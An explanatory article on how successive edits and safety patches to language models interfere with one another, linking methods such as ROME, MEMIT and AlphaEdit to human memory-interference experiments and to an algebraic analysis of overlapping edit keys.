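# How successive edits and patches interfere with one another in language models

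## What an edit or patch changes, and how two of them can interact

Model editing and patching are ways of changing a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. Developers may want to change a model already in use because, for example, a fact has gone out of date, users have found a phrasing that draws out dangerous instructions, or someone with a legal claim wants material removed. An *edit* is a change meant to alter one fact or association and leave the rest alone. A *patch* is any update that a developer makes after release to correct a behaviour, and a *safety patch* is one meant to reduce harmful behaviour, such as toxic output or compliance with dangerous requests.

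A model in long use collects many such changes, and they can interfere with one another. A later patch may undo an earlier one, or an earlier patch may block a later one. The usual tests of an editing method miss both problems because they check each edit on its own, as Li, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023).

### What an edit has to do

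Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). A prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" supplies the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, so the model completes the prompt with "baseball" instead.

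The edit should succeed on that direct question (efficacy, or reliability). It should also hold under paraphrase, such as "What sport does he play professionally?" (generalization). And it should leave other facts unchanged, such as that Magic Johnson plays basketball (locality, or specificity).

An edit can succeed on the direct question and still alter facts that were not meant to change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, taught GPT-J a set of false facts by ordinary further training on one layer. The false answer was then more probable than the true one for every edited fact and for 96.6% of the paraphrases. But for similar subjects outside the edit, the true answer was more probable only 10.3% of the time, down from 83.0%. In another trial, two editing methods meant to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine also made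 the model describe Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, as a medical scientist.

An edit can pass all three tests and still have limits that they don't measure. Edits work in one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says when asked about Seattle's landmarks. An edit also may not carry over to other kinds of output. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited models that produce both text and images, teaching them, for instance, that apples are blue. Success in text reached about 92%, but at best 18.5% of the images showed the new fact. Many papers therefore also test general ability, usually with a broad exam such as MMLU, as *SCAN* (2026) does.

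### Ways of changing a model

*Locate-then-edit* methods find the layers that store a fact and rewrite their weights by formula. The best-known early one is ROME, which Meng and colleagues based on a tracing experiment. They scrambled the subject's name inside the model, then restored one internal activation at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The decisive activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name (a token is a word or piece of a word). ROME uses the activation there as the *edit key*. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, it computes an output vector that makes the model output "Paris", then adjusts one layer so that the key for "Space Needle" produces that vector.

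MEMIT, from the *Mass-Editing Memory* paper, spreads the change over several layers and can compute thousands of edits in a single update, which is called *batch editing*. In *sequential editing*, the developer applies edits one after another, each to the model produced by the previous edit. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) includes persistence through such a sequence in its definition of a reliable edit.

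Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced AlphaEdit for sequential editing in *AlphaEdit* (2024). The method removes the part of each update that would change the layer's response to facts worth preserving, and adds a term to protect earlier edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the protection is only approximate because it is based on a finite sample of facts. It can also fail after many edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after 1,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits, Qwen2.5-7B scored at chance level on MMLU.

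*Fine-tuning* continues training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added inside the layers. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B with 40 million trainable weights, or 0.59% of the model's size (*Patching LLMs Like Software*, 2025). Neither method targets the place where a particular fact is stored.

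*Unlearning* is training meant to remove knowledge or a capability. A common method lowers the probability of the unwanted text while training on other text to preserve the model's other knowledge and capabilities. Unlike an edit, unlearning doesn't have to add a new answer. Removal is hard to verify because a model that has lost a piece of knowledge can behave exactly like one that has only stopped expressing it.

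Some patches leave the model's weights unchanged. The safety patch that Arif and colleagues propose is a prefix of 50 learned artificial tokens added to the start of every input. The prefix is trained first to imitate a safer model's replies, and then to favor those replies over the original model's own. It takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model, and deleting it restores the original model exactly. Other external methods store corrected facts in a separate memory or write them into the prompt.

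### Override, coexist, block

Suppose a hospital runs a chat assistant. The developer first edits it to name the hospital's new director, and later trains a safety patch so that the assistant refuses to explain how to poison someone.

- **Override:** the later change displaces the earlier one. The assistant refuses the poisoning questions but has gone back to naming the old director.
- **Coexist:** both changes hold. It names the new director and refuses.
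- **Block:** the earlier change keeps the later one from taking hold. The assistant names the new director and goes on explaining poisons, although the same safety patch works on a copy that never received the edit.

The comparison with the unedited copy matters. Without it, a blocked patch looks the same as a patch that was never any good.

*RAG or Learning?* (2026) reports a case of override. An editor called WISE was given several dated versions of the same fact in turn, and later versions overwrote earlier ones until a single answer dominated, even for questions about the past. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example of coexistence. It applied 100 ROME edits one at a time to a model that fills in text over several passes instead of from left to right. At the end, about 99% of the edits still worked on the direct question. But the edits disturbed the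 rest of the model more as they accumulated, with locality falling from 100% after one edit to about 73% after 100.

There is less evidence that one edit can block later ones. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) identifies a small shared set of weights on which ROME depends, and shows that masking those weights prevents further edits. But the masking was deliberate, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary edit can have the same effect. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) tests this more closely by switching the same facts between true and false answers over three rounds to see whether edited memory is as easy to change as the original was.

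### Direct conflict and collateral interference

Whether an override is desirable depends on how the two changes relate. Two changes are in *direct conflict* when they cannot both be right. The MEMIT paper excludes such pairs from a batch by definition. No two requests may share a subject and relation but name different objects, so a single update cannot make Michael Jordan both a baseball player and a footballer. No such rule is available for edits made over months of use. If a company appoints one chief executive in March and another in October, the developer wants the October edit to override the March one, and the failure to worry about is that the model still gives the March answer.

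Two edits can directly conflict even when they have different subjects and relations. In an example from Li and colleagues, one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the next changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice, so both determine who is married to Jacques. They also describe conflicts that depend on a third fact. If one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French and the next changes the language Shakespeare wrote in to German, the two conflict only because Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. Safety patches can conflict in the same way. For example, one patch might teach a model to refuse all questions about drug doses, and a later one, meant to correct over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), might teach it to answer them when a nurse asks.

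*Collateral interference* occurs when one change disturbs another that is compatible with it, so overriding the earlier change is simply damage. As in the Millikan problem, an edit damages something it was not meant to change, but here that is an earlier correction. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compared sequences in which the first and last edits concerned the same subject with sequences in which they concerned different ones. The first edit came out much worse when the last one shared its subject, even though two facts about one person can both be true. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) attributes a similar loss, in models that read images as well as text, to successive edits reusing the same small set of weights.

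Arif and colleagues found collateral interference between safety patches too. Without a patch, Llama-2-7B gave at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts to every test prompt. A prefix trained against toxicity cut that to 43% of prompts. When they trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the figure rose to 58%, even though avoiding gender stereotypes doesn't require toxic language. The further training partly overrode the toxicity patch, but the model was still far less toxic than with no patch, so the three outcomes are best treated as matters of degree.

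### The patch-by-step table

To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to test every change after every step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the standard way to record the results, for image classifiers that learned 20 tasks in a row. Their table has a row for each stage of training and a column for each task, so R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i. The same layout works for edits. For instance, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) splits its edits into five batches and, after each one, tests that batch and all earlier ones.

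The numbers below are invented. Patch 1 corrects a set of outdated facts, patch 2 reduces toxic replies, and patch 3 makes the model refuse to write phishing emails. Each patch has its own test prompts, and its score is the percentage of them on which the model behaves as intended.

| Model tested | Patch 1 test | Patch 2 test | Patch 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| After patch 1 | **95** | 20 | 30 |
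| After patch 2 | 92 | **90** | 28 |
| After patch 3 | 40 | 88 | **50** |
| Control: patch 3 only | 5 | 21 | 90 |

The bold diagonal gives each patch's score just after its own step. Patches 1 and 2 worked well at that point, but patch 3 worked only in part. The entries below each bold score show *retention*, or how well the patch still works after later changes. Patch 1's score dropped only slightly after patch 2, from 95 to 92, but fell to 40 after patch 3, which largely overrode it. Patch 2 lost only two points after patch 3, so those two patches coexist. Harm from later learning to earlier learning is called *retroactive interference*, a term borrowed from research on human memory.

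*Proactive interference* is the harm that earlier learning does to later learning, and measuring it requires the control row. Patch 3 reached 50 on the already patched model but reaches 90 on an untouched one, so the 40-point shortfall comes from the model's history, not from a weak patch. To find out whether patch 1 or patch 2 was responsible, the developer would need two more copies of the model, one with patches 1 and 3 and one with patches 2 and 3.

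*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar measure called "intransigence", a model's inability to learn something new. But its reference model trains on the data for all the tasks together, so the reference model differs from the tested model in more than its history. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much a score rises during its own step. For patch 3, the rise is 22 points, from 28 to 50, which is hard to interpret without knowing that the control gained 60.

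Many papers condense the table into the average of its last full row. In the example that average is 59, a number equally compatible with quite different histories. Take three other imaginary models that each average 60:

- Model A scores 0, 90 and 90 on patches 1, 2 and 3. Patch 1 once stood at 90, and a later patch overrode it.
- Model B scores 90, 90 and 0. Patch 3 never took hold, though it reaches 90 on an untouched model, so something blocked it.
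- Model C scores 60 on all three. Each patch was mediocre from the day it arrived, and nothing has interfered with anything.

Reporting the whole last row helps, but a 0 for patch 2 could still mean either that its effect was lost or that it never worked. Chaudhry and colleagues pointed out that average accuracy gives no information about forgetting or intransigence. The average also becomes less sensitive to the newest patch as more are added, because each patch counts for less. With twenty patches, a model that stays at 90 on the first nineteen and scores 0 on the twentieth still averages 85.5.

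Averaging the drops in score instead of the scores themselves also causes problems. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined *backward transfer* as the mean change in each earlier task's score from just after that task was learned to the end of the sequence. In the example it is −28.5, which is far from the change for either patch 1 (−55) or patch 2 (−2). The measure also favours patches that never worked well. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) compares a model that falls from 100% to 80% on its first task with one that falls from 40% to 30%. The second model loses fewer points but a larger share of what it had learned.

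## What experiments on human memory found, and what they predict

Since the 1890s, psychologists have studied how old and new learning interfere with each other. Their results can't establish anything about language models, because brains and networks may forget for different reasons, but they suggest what to look for. Some of the experiments also distinguish between losing an answer and being unable to retrieve it, which matters for models too.

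### Two answers to one cue

John Bergström published the first such experiment in 1893, as MacLeod recounts in *Interference theory*. People sorted 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card, then sorted the reshuffled deck with the piles in new places. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often followed the old layout by mistake. To rule out tiredness, Bergström also had people sort a second deck with different words or pictures, which took about as long as the first. The slowdown therefore came from the old layout, an effect called proactive interference. The unrelated deck was a control, like the control row in a patch-by-step table.

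Later researchers mostly used paired lists. A person learns a list of pairs, A-B, in which each A is a cue and each B is its answer, and then a second list, A-C, with the same cues and new answers. *Does Recall after Sleep-Dependent Memory Consolidation Reinstate Sensitivity to Retroactive Interference?* (Deliens, Schmitz and colleagues, 2013) used French words, pairing the cue *cheval* (horse) first with *salon* (lounge) and later with *canal* (channel). Editing a fact has the same form, with the subject and relation as the cue and the object as the answer.

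Experimenters measure retroactive interference by comparing recall of the B answers with recall of B answers whose cues were never paired with a second answer. They measure proactive interference by comparing recall of the C answers in people who learned A-B first with recall in people who didn't.

Deliens and colleagues measured retroactive interference within each person. Their 23 participants learned 28 pairs, and three days later learned a second list that reused only half of the cues. The 16 who had learned in the evening and slept that night recalled 33% of the first-list answers whose cues were reused and 45% of the others. When the same people had stayed awake the first night, they recalled 43% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected sleep to protect the memories, so even in this standard design the size of the effect is hard to predict.

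The lower score could mean that the old answer has become weaker, or that the new one comes to mind first and blocks it. John McGeoch favoured the second explanation, competition. As *Interference and Forgetting* summarises it, several answers become attached to one cue, and retrieving one blocks the others. But Melton and Irwin found in 1940 that competition could not be the whole explanation. The more their participants practised the second list, the worse they remembered the first, yet they gave *fewer* second-list answers by mistake. Melton and Irwin concluded that people also *unlearn* the old answers, which get weaker when they come to mind during practice on the second list and turn out to be wrong.

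Barnes and Underwood (1959) changed the test to separate the two explanations. Their participants learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they got all eight right. They then practised new adjectives for the same syllables, and had to give *both* adjectives when they saw a syllable. Delprato explains in a thesis on unlearning that an untimed test like this removes most of the competition, because a person can give the new answer and then the old one. As practice continued, recall of the new adjectives rose and recall of the old ones fell, so competition did not cause all of the loss. The loss was gradual, and after 20 rounds on the second list people could still give about half of the old adjectives.

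Barnes and Underwood compared this to extinction, in which a response becomes less likely without disappearing from memory. In a later analysis, Martin found that recall of the two answers was independent. A person who remembered the new answer to a cue was no less likely to remember the old one, which also counts against the idea that the new answer simply replaces the old one.

Early neural networks forgot much more abruptly than people do. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the sums that involve one, then the 17 sums that involve two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. A second experiment, closer to Barnes and Underwood's design, also produced a sudden loss. Networks do not always forget like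 this, and the diffusion language model kept nearly all of its 100 ROME edits. But the contrast with people is a reason not to assume that an effect measured in humans will be the same size in a model.

### How earlier learning harms later learning

For half a century, most of the research concerned retroactive interference. That changed in 1957, when Underwood tried to explain why published experiments gave such different estimates of how much people forget in a day. Underwood gathered the studies that reported how many lists each participant had already learned, and plotted recall of the newest list against that number. People who had learned only one list recalled 70–80% of it a day later, according to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*. People who had learned twenty earlier lists recalled about 20% of the newest one.

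Pooled results like these could mislead, since the experiments may have differed in other ways. But Greenberg and Underwood had already found in a single study that recall of a final list got worse with each additional earlier list. MacLeod describes two more results that fit. Bugelski found that answers from a first list still appeared as mistakes on a tenth, and Keppel and Underwood found that a single earlier item was enough to harm memory over a few seconds.

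In Underwood's data, the earlier lists didn't prevent people from learning the last one, but a day later people had forgotten more of it than they would have if it had been their first. The equivalent in a model would be a patch that scores well when first applied but deteriorates more under later patches because of the patches that came before it. To detect this, a developer would have to apply the later patches to the control copy as well.

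### Similarity, and the return of old answers

Interference depends heavily on how similar the old and new material are. In a 1920 experiment by Robinson, 15 people studied four-digit numbers for three minutes, then spent three minutes on a second task. Studying more four-digit numbers made their recall of the originals considerably worse. Multiplying four-digit numbers, studying poetry and reading prose all did far less harm. Robinson later doubted that anyone could measure similarity well enough to study it properly.

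Part of the difficulty is that two tasks can be similar in their inputs, their outputs, or the rule that connects them. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* uses a mathematical model of a simple network to separate the first two. Similar inputs with dissimilar outputs were the worst combination, both for keeping the old task and for learning the new one. Dissimilar inputs with similar outputs were relatively harmless. The A-B, A-C design and a second edit to the same fact are both extreme cases of the harmful combination.

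Old answers can also come back. Briggs (1954) gave people a cue during and after practice on a second list and asked for the first answer that came to mind. First-list answers became rarer during practice, then partly returned after it ended, which psychologists call *spontaneous recovery*. In a 1948 study by Underwood, people tested after five hours recalled the second list better than the first. After two days they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten some of the second list and none of the first, even though nobody had retrained them on the first.

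How easily people retrieve a memory also depends on the setting and the kind of test. Bilodeau and Schlosberg found that people remembered the first list better if they had learned the second in a different room. In a long series of experiments in 1914, Heine found strong retroactive interference when people had to recall the items but none when they only had to recognise them. Other researchers later did find interference in recognition. Still, people can fail to recall something from scratch even though an easier test would show that they remember it.

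### Noticing that something has changed

Interference also shrinks when people can tell the old material from the new. When people memorize three words at a time from a single category, their recall gets worse from trial to trial, then recovers when the category changes, for instance from fruits to animals. Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) used a change so slight that people missed it, from outdoor games in the first three trials to indoor games in the fourth. Recall recovered only if the experimenters pointed out the difference, but it recovered even when they waited until the test to do so. This means that the participants had stored what they needed and lacked only a way to pick it out.

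Wahlheim and Jacoby (2013) applied a similar idea to paired lists in which some of the answers changed. They asked people for the newer answer and whether they remembered that the pair had changed. The earlier answer interfered with recall of the newer one only when people didn't remember the change, and could even help when they did. So a person who stores "it was B, and then it became C" can keep both. The evidence is partly correlational, though, so the pairs that people remember as changed may simply be the ones they learned best.

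### Does recalling a memory make it changeable?

Explanations of the interference experiments assume that later learning can compete with a stored memory or gradually weaken it. The theory of *reconsolidation* makes the stronger claim that recalling a memory makes it unstable, and that the brain has to store it again over the following hours. Disrupting this process could damage the memory itself.

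The modern theory began with an experiment on rats by Nader and colleagues (2000), which targeted the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Others had reported similar results some 30 years before. *Mechanisms of Memory Updating* (Kiley and Parks, 2022) describes the usual design, which takes three sessions. In the first, the animal learns to fear something that comes with a shock. In the second, the experimenters remind the animal of it without giving the shock, then inject either a drug that stops cells from making new proteins or a harmless substitute. In the third, they test the animal's fear. Animals that receive the drug after a reminder later show less fear, as if they had lost the memory, but the drug doesn't affect the memory if there was no reminder.

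Such drugs are too toxic for most research on people, so researchers use new learning as the disruption instead. In Hupbach and colleagues' 2007 study, participants memorised a set of objects. Two days later, some returned to the same room and described what they had done there, while the others went to a different room and had no reminder. Everyone then learned a second set, and two days after that tried to recall the first. People who had received the reminder mixed in significantly more objects from the second set. When asked to recall the second set instead, they did not mix in more objects from the first. The reminder also had no effect on how many of the original objects people recalled correctly. So the result, if sound, shows new material getting into an old memory, not the loss of that memory.

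Schwabe and Wolf (2009) did report a loss in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*. They divided 96 students into four groups of 24. In two groups, each student described two happy, two neutral and two unhappy recent events from their own life. One of these groups then spent five minutes memorising an unfamiliar folk tale. A third group memorised the tale without recalling anything first, and the fourth did neither. A week later, the group that had done both gave fewer details of neutral events than any other group, but their memories of happy and unhappy events were unaffected.

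Schwabe and Wolf had predicted that learning the tale would harm autobiographical memories in general, but it harmed only one of the three types. Two of the comparison groups hadn't described their events before the final test, whereas the other groups had done so once. The fairest comparison is with the group that recalled the events but didn't learn the tale, and the difference held there too. No one mixed parts of the tale into their own memories, so the effect differed from the one in Hupbach's study, although both teams attributed their results to reconsolidation.

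Fernández, Bavassi and colleagues (2016), in *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans*, tested 301 people in four experiments and concluded that new learning disrupts a reactivated memory only if the two use the same memory system or are both unpleasant. The support from their first experiment, with 13 people per group, is indirect. Participants learned pairs of nonsense syllables, and a day later learned a list of invented words, with or without a reminder of the syllables. Learning the invented words increased errors on the syllables whether or not participants had been reminded of them. The researchers inferred that only the reminded group had a damaged memory, mainly because that group later did better on the invented words. They reasoned that an intact memory of the syllables would have interfered with recalling those words. This inference may be right, but it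 requires an extra theory about how one act of recall affects the next.

### Failed replications and rival explanations

Attempts to repeat the human results have had little success. Walker and colleagues used sequences of finger taps in one of the first studies to report the effect in people. Hardwicke and colleagues (2016) repeated that experiment several times and did not find the effect. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2019), in *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis*, cite the work of Hardwicke and colleagues and of Klingmüller and colleagues as bringing the human studies, including Hupbach's, into question.

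Levy, Mika and colleagues (2018) tested for the effect in three new experiments, reported in *Behavioral reconsolidation interference with episodic memory within-subjects is elusive*, and did not find it. In the first, 40 people saw pictures of 200 objects. The next day they read the names of 100 of those objects and rated how well they remembered each picture. They then studied different pictures of 100 objects, half of which they had just been reminded of. On the third day they had to pick out each original picture from a pair that showed the same kind of object.

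Studying a second picture clearly lowered accuracy. The reminder did not increase that harm, and accuracy was slightly better with a reminder than without. Levy and colleagues calculated that the data were almost ten times as likely if the reminder made no difference as if it increased the harm. They wondered whether too much time had passed between the reminders and the new pictures, so in the second experiment they alternated the two for another 40 people. The reminders did not increase the harm there either.

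These null results are informative because the test was sensitive enough to detect ordinary interference. They make it hard to argue that recall generally leaves human memories open to damage, though they don't directly contradict Hupbach and colleagues, who found a change in intrusions but not in accuracy.

The animal results also have a rival explanation. Animals and people remember better when they are in the same internal state as during learning, an effect called *state dependency*. The drugs in reconsolidation experiments produce a strong and unusual state, and Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio propose that this state becomes part of the memory while the memory is active. An animal tested without the drug then lacks an important cue, so it appears to have forgotten. In their own experiments, a second dose of the drug just before the test brought the memory back, which would be impossible if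 the first dose had erased it.

They acknowledge that some studies have failed to find this recovery, and that state dependency alone can't explain the human experiments, which involve no drugs. For those they propose a broader idea, *memory integration*, in which an active memory quickly takes in new information, adding it to the old without replacing it.

Kiley and Parks tested reconsolidation against state dependency with 64 people in four groups of 16. Everyone learned one list of 25 words, learned another the next day, and tried to recall both on the third day, always in the same room with the same experimenter. On day two, day three or both, three of the groups also spent ten minutes writing about a very sad event in their lives. If the room reactivates the first list, as Hupbach's group had argued, all four groups should have mixed second-list words into it. Only the group whose mood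 stayed neutral throughout showed the expected pattern, putting an average of 3.9 words from the second list into the first and 2.4 from the first into the second. The result fits state dependency better than reconsolidation, but it needs repeating because each group had only 16 people.

### The same task for people and networks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave the same sequence of tasks to 305 people and to small neural networks. Each person had a matching network that went through the same trials in the same order.

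Learners had to work out where plants grow on a circular planet. Each of six plants had one location in summer and another in winter, and a fixed rule connected the two. For instance, the winter location might always be 120° clockwise from the summer one. After 120 trials (task A), six new plants appeared without announcement (task B). The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for the "Near" group, and shifted by 180° for the "Far" group. All groups then returned to the original plants, with no feedback on the winter locations. Holton and colleagues measured interference as the probability that a learner now applied the task B rule to the task A plants.

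Interference in the networks was all or nothing. In the Near condition, they learned task B quickly but completely overwrote rule A, and applied rule B to the old plants. In the Far condition, they learned task B more slowly and afterwards went back to rule A without interference. After Near training, both tasks used the same directions in the networks' internal activity, so learning task B overwrote rule A. After Far training, task B used directions at right angles to those of task A, so learning one did not disturb the other.

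People showed the same trend, but more weakly. When task B began, the Near group benefited more than the Far group from what they already knew. When they returned to task A, they were also more likely to use the wrong rule. Both findings held in a second, preregistered sample.

But in the Near group, 47.5% had switched to rule B for the old plants, and the rest had returned to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the first group *lumpers* and the second *splitters*. The lumpers adapted better to task B and were better at working out the winter location of a plant for which they had never received feedback. The splitters were better at remembering individual summer locations and at saying whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (90% correct, against 76% for the lumpers). This is consistent with Wahlheim and Jacoby's finding, since the people who kept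 the old rule were also better at keeping track of when they had learned something.

Networks could behave like either group, depending on the size of their initial weights. With small initial weights, they represented the tasks compactly, through the shared rule, and in the Near condition they always carried rule B back to task A. With large initial weights, their representations had many more dimensions and kept the plants more distinct. The probability of carrying rule B back to task A fell to 0.2, but these networks were worse at applying the rule to a plant they had not fully seen. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, ran the same task on networks with a separate module for each task. The separation mattered mainly when the representations had few dimensions.

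The order of training also matters. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues (2025) taught people two tasks, either mixed together or one after the other. With mixed training, people performed worse when the tasks had similar structures than when they had different ones. If this carries over to language models, computing similar edits in a batch might be no safer than applying them in sequence.

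Holton's networks had only two layers and, in the main experiments, no nonlinear steps. The human session took about 35 minutes. The study did not record brain activity, so nobody knows whether the splitters' brains kept the tasks apart the way the networks did. It does show that similarity can produce the same pattern of interference in two very different learners.

### Five predictions for models

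Three differences limit how far the human results carry over to language models. A model's weights change only when a developer runs an update, so answering a question doesn't trigger an update in the way that reconsolidation theory requires of recall. There is also no known period after an update in which the weights are unstable and have to settle. And a stored model doesn't change over time, so an old answer can't recover over two days as it did in Underwood's participants. Within those limits, the human work suggests five predictions.

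1. Similar changes interfere more than dissimilar ones. This is the best-supported of the five, with evidence from Robinson's numbers, from the mathematics of simple networks and from Holton's task. The worst case should be two edits that give different answers to the same question. The next worst should be changes that share a subject or cover nearly the same kind of request.

2. Interference runs in both directions. Later changes should damage earlier ones, and a long history of changes should make new ones harder to apply or quicker to fade. The human evidence for this is strong, but it does not show which direction will dominate in a model. The answer could also differ for a model that reads several successive values of a fact in one prompt, since its weights don't change at all.

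3. Displaced answers can return. People often still have an answer that they no longer give, and a different cue or setting can bring it back. In a model the trigger would have to be something other than time, such as a rephrased question, a later update that weakens the newer answer, or a short spell of retraining. A model whose old answer is truly gone should need as much training to relearn it as it would to learn a new fact.

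4. Reactivating the old answer during an update changes the outcome. This prediction has weak foundations. The human effect has often failed to replicate, and its supporters disagree about its direction. Reconsolidation theory implies damage to the old answer, while integration theory implies a mixture of old and new. A fair test would have the model produce its old answer just before each training step, and compare the result with the same training without that prompt. The update text should be identical in both cases. If only one version contained the words "no longer Pierre", it would also be marking the fact as changed.

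5. Marking a change *as* a change helps both versions survive. An edit normally swaps one answer for another and leaves no record that there was a swap. Training text that says who the hospital's director was until March, and who has held the post since, should make it easier for the model to answer questions about either period. The human evidence is moderately good, though some of it is correlational. Whether a developer would want this depends on the change. It is useful for a fact that was once true. For a safety patch it could be a drawback, since the old behaviour is the thing that the developer is trying to get rid of.

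## Why changes stored in the same weights disturb one another

When a formula writes edits into a single layer, we can measure exactly how similar they are, though Robinson doubted that anyone could do this for tasks. A little algebra then shows how much each edit disturbs the others.

### A layer as a memory

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the same kind of weight matrix, in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They treat this matrix, W, as a memory in which multiplying W by a list of numbers, the key k, retrieves another list, the value v = Wk. In LLaMA-3-8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096. For an edit, k is the edit key, taken at the last token of the subject's name, and v is the value that produces the new answer.

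A weight matrix stores many facts in the same weights. Every key is multiplied by those weights, so a change made for one key can alter the output for any other.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from ROME's update for a single edit. Suppose W already maps the stored keys K to the stored values V as closely as any matrix can, which means that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. The editor wants the matrix W′ that still fits the stored pairs as well as possible but gives exactly v for the edited key k. That extra requirement adds a term Λkᵀ, so W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Choosing Λ so that W′k = v then gives:

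W′ = W + (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term δ = v − Wk is the gap between the value the edit requires and the value the layer currently gives. In practice, editing methods estimate C from ordinary text such as Wikipedia. C records which directions are common among keys, and C⁻¹ steers the update away from those directions.

To find out what the edit does to another fact, multiply W′ by that fact's key, x:

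W′x = Wx + p(k, x) δ, where p(k, x) = kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k

The number p is the *key overlap*. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has no overlap with it after accounting for C. An edit therefore shifts the output for each other fact by p times the change intended for the edited fact.

Each new edit in a sequence shifts the values stored by all earlier edits, so the first of 1,000 edits is shifted 999 times and the last is not shifted at all. The interference affects only earlier edits because the formula gives the newest edit exactly its intended value, regardless of what came before. Within this layer, an old edit therefore can't block a new one.

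### An example with two edits

In a small example that leaves out C, each key has two numbers and the output has one. The overlap of two keys of length 1 is then their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8. The weights start at (0, 0).

1. Edit 1 asks for an output of 1 at the key (1, 0). The layer gives 0, so δ = 1 and the weights become (1, 0). The output for the second key rises to 0.8, although nobody asked for that.
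2. Edit 2 asks for an output of 0 at the key (0.8, 0.6). The layer gives 0.8, so δ = −0.8. The weights change by −0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) and become (0.36, −0.48).
3. The second key now gives 0, as requested. The output for the first key has shifted by 0.8 × −0.8 = −0.64, so it falls from 1 to 0.36.

The unedited layer already gave 0 for the second key. Edit 2 only repairs the damage from edit 1, by undoing most of edit 1.

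The two requests are compatible, though. Solving them together means finding weights (a, b) with a = 1 and 0.8a + 0.6b = 0, which gives (1, −4/3) and satisfies both edits exactly. But these weights are larger, with a length of 1.67 instead of 0.6, and the length rises steeply with the overlap. If the keys overlapped by 0.99, the joint solution would have a length of about 7.1. Larger weights also mean larger side effects on keys that belong to neither edit.

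Replay (mixing earlier training examples into later training) reaches the same solution gradually. If the editor repeatedly applies edit 1 and then edit 2, the output for the first key is 0.36 after the first round, 0.59 after the second and 0.74 after the third. The closer the keys are, the more rounds it takes.

If two edits have identical keys, no weights can satisfy both, because the same key can't produce both 1 and 0. Under ROME's formula, the later edit completely overwrites the earlier one. A method that keeps the first edit's output fixed can't make the second edit.

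### Override, coexistence and blocking from one equation

ROME's formula insists on the new value. Other editors balance the new value against the outputs they want to preserve, using an update of the form δkᵀA⁻¹. The matrix A adds up the new key and all the protected keys, each multiplied by its own transpose and weighted by how much it matters. The output for any key x then changes by:

δ × (kᵀA⁻¹x)

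The bracketed term is the share of the requested change that takes hold when x is the new edit's key, and the share that spills over to the old edit when x is the old edit's key. The table shows both shares for two keys of length 1. Under "strong protection", the old key has 100 times the weight of the new one, and a small constant (0.01 in every direction) represents everything else the layer should preserve.

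| Key overlap | Protection of the old edit | Share of the new edit that takes hold | Share that spills onto the old edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 99% | 0% | Coexist |
| 0 | Strong | 99% | 0% | Coexist |
| 0.8 | None | 99% | 79% | Mostly override |
| 0.8 | Strong | 97% | 0.02% | Coexist |
| 1 | None | 99% | 99% | Override |
| 1 | Strong | 1% | 1% | Block |

When the keys overlap by 0.8, protection preserves the old edit and barely weakens the new one, though it requires larger weights. When the keys are identical, the new edit can take effect only to the extent that it displaces the old one, so protection just makes the old edit block the new one instead of being overridden by it.

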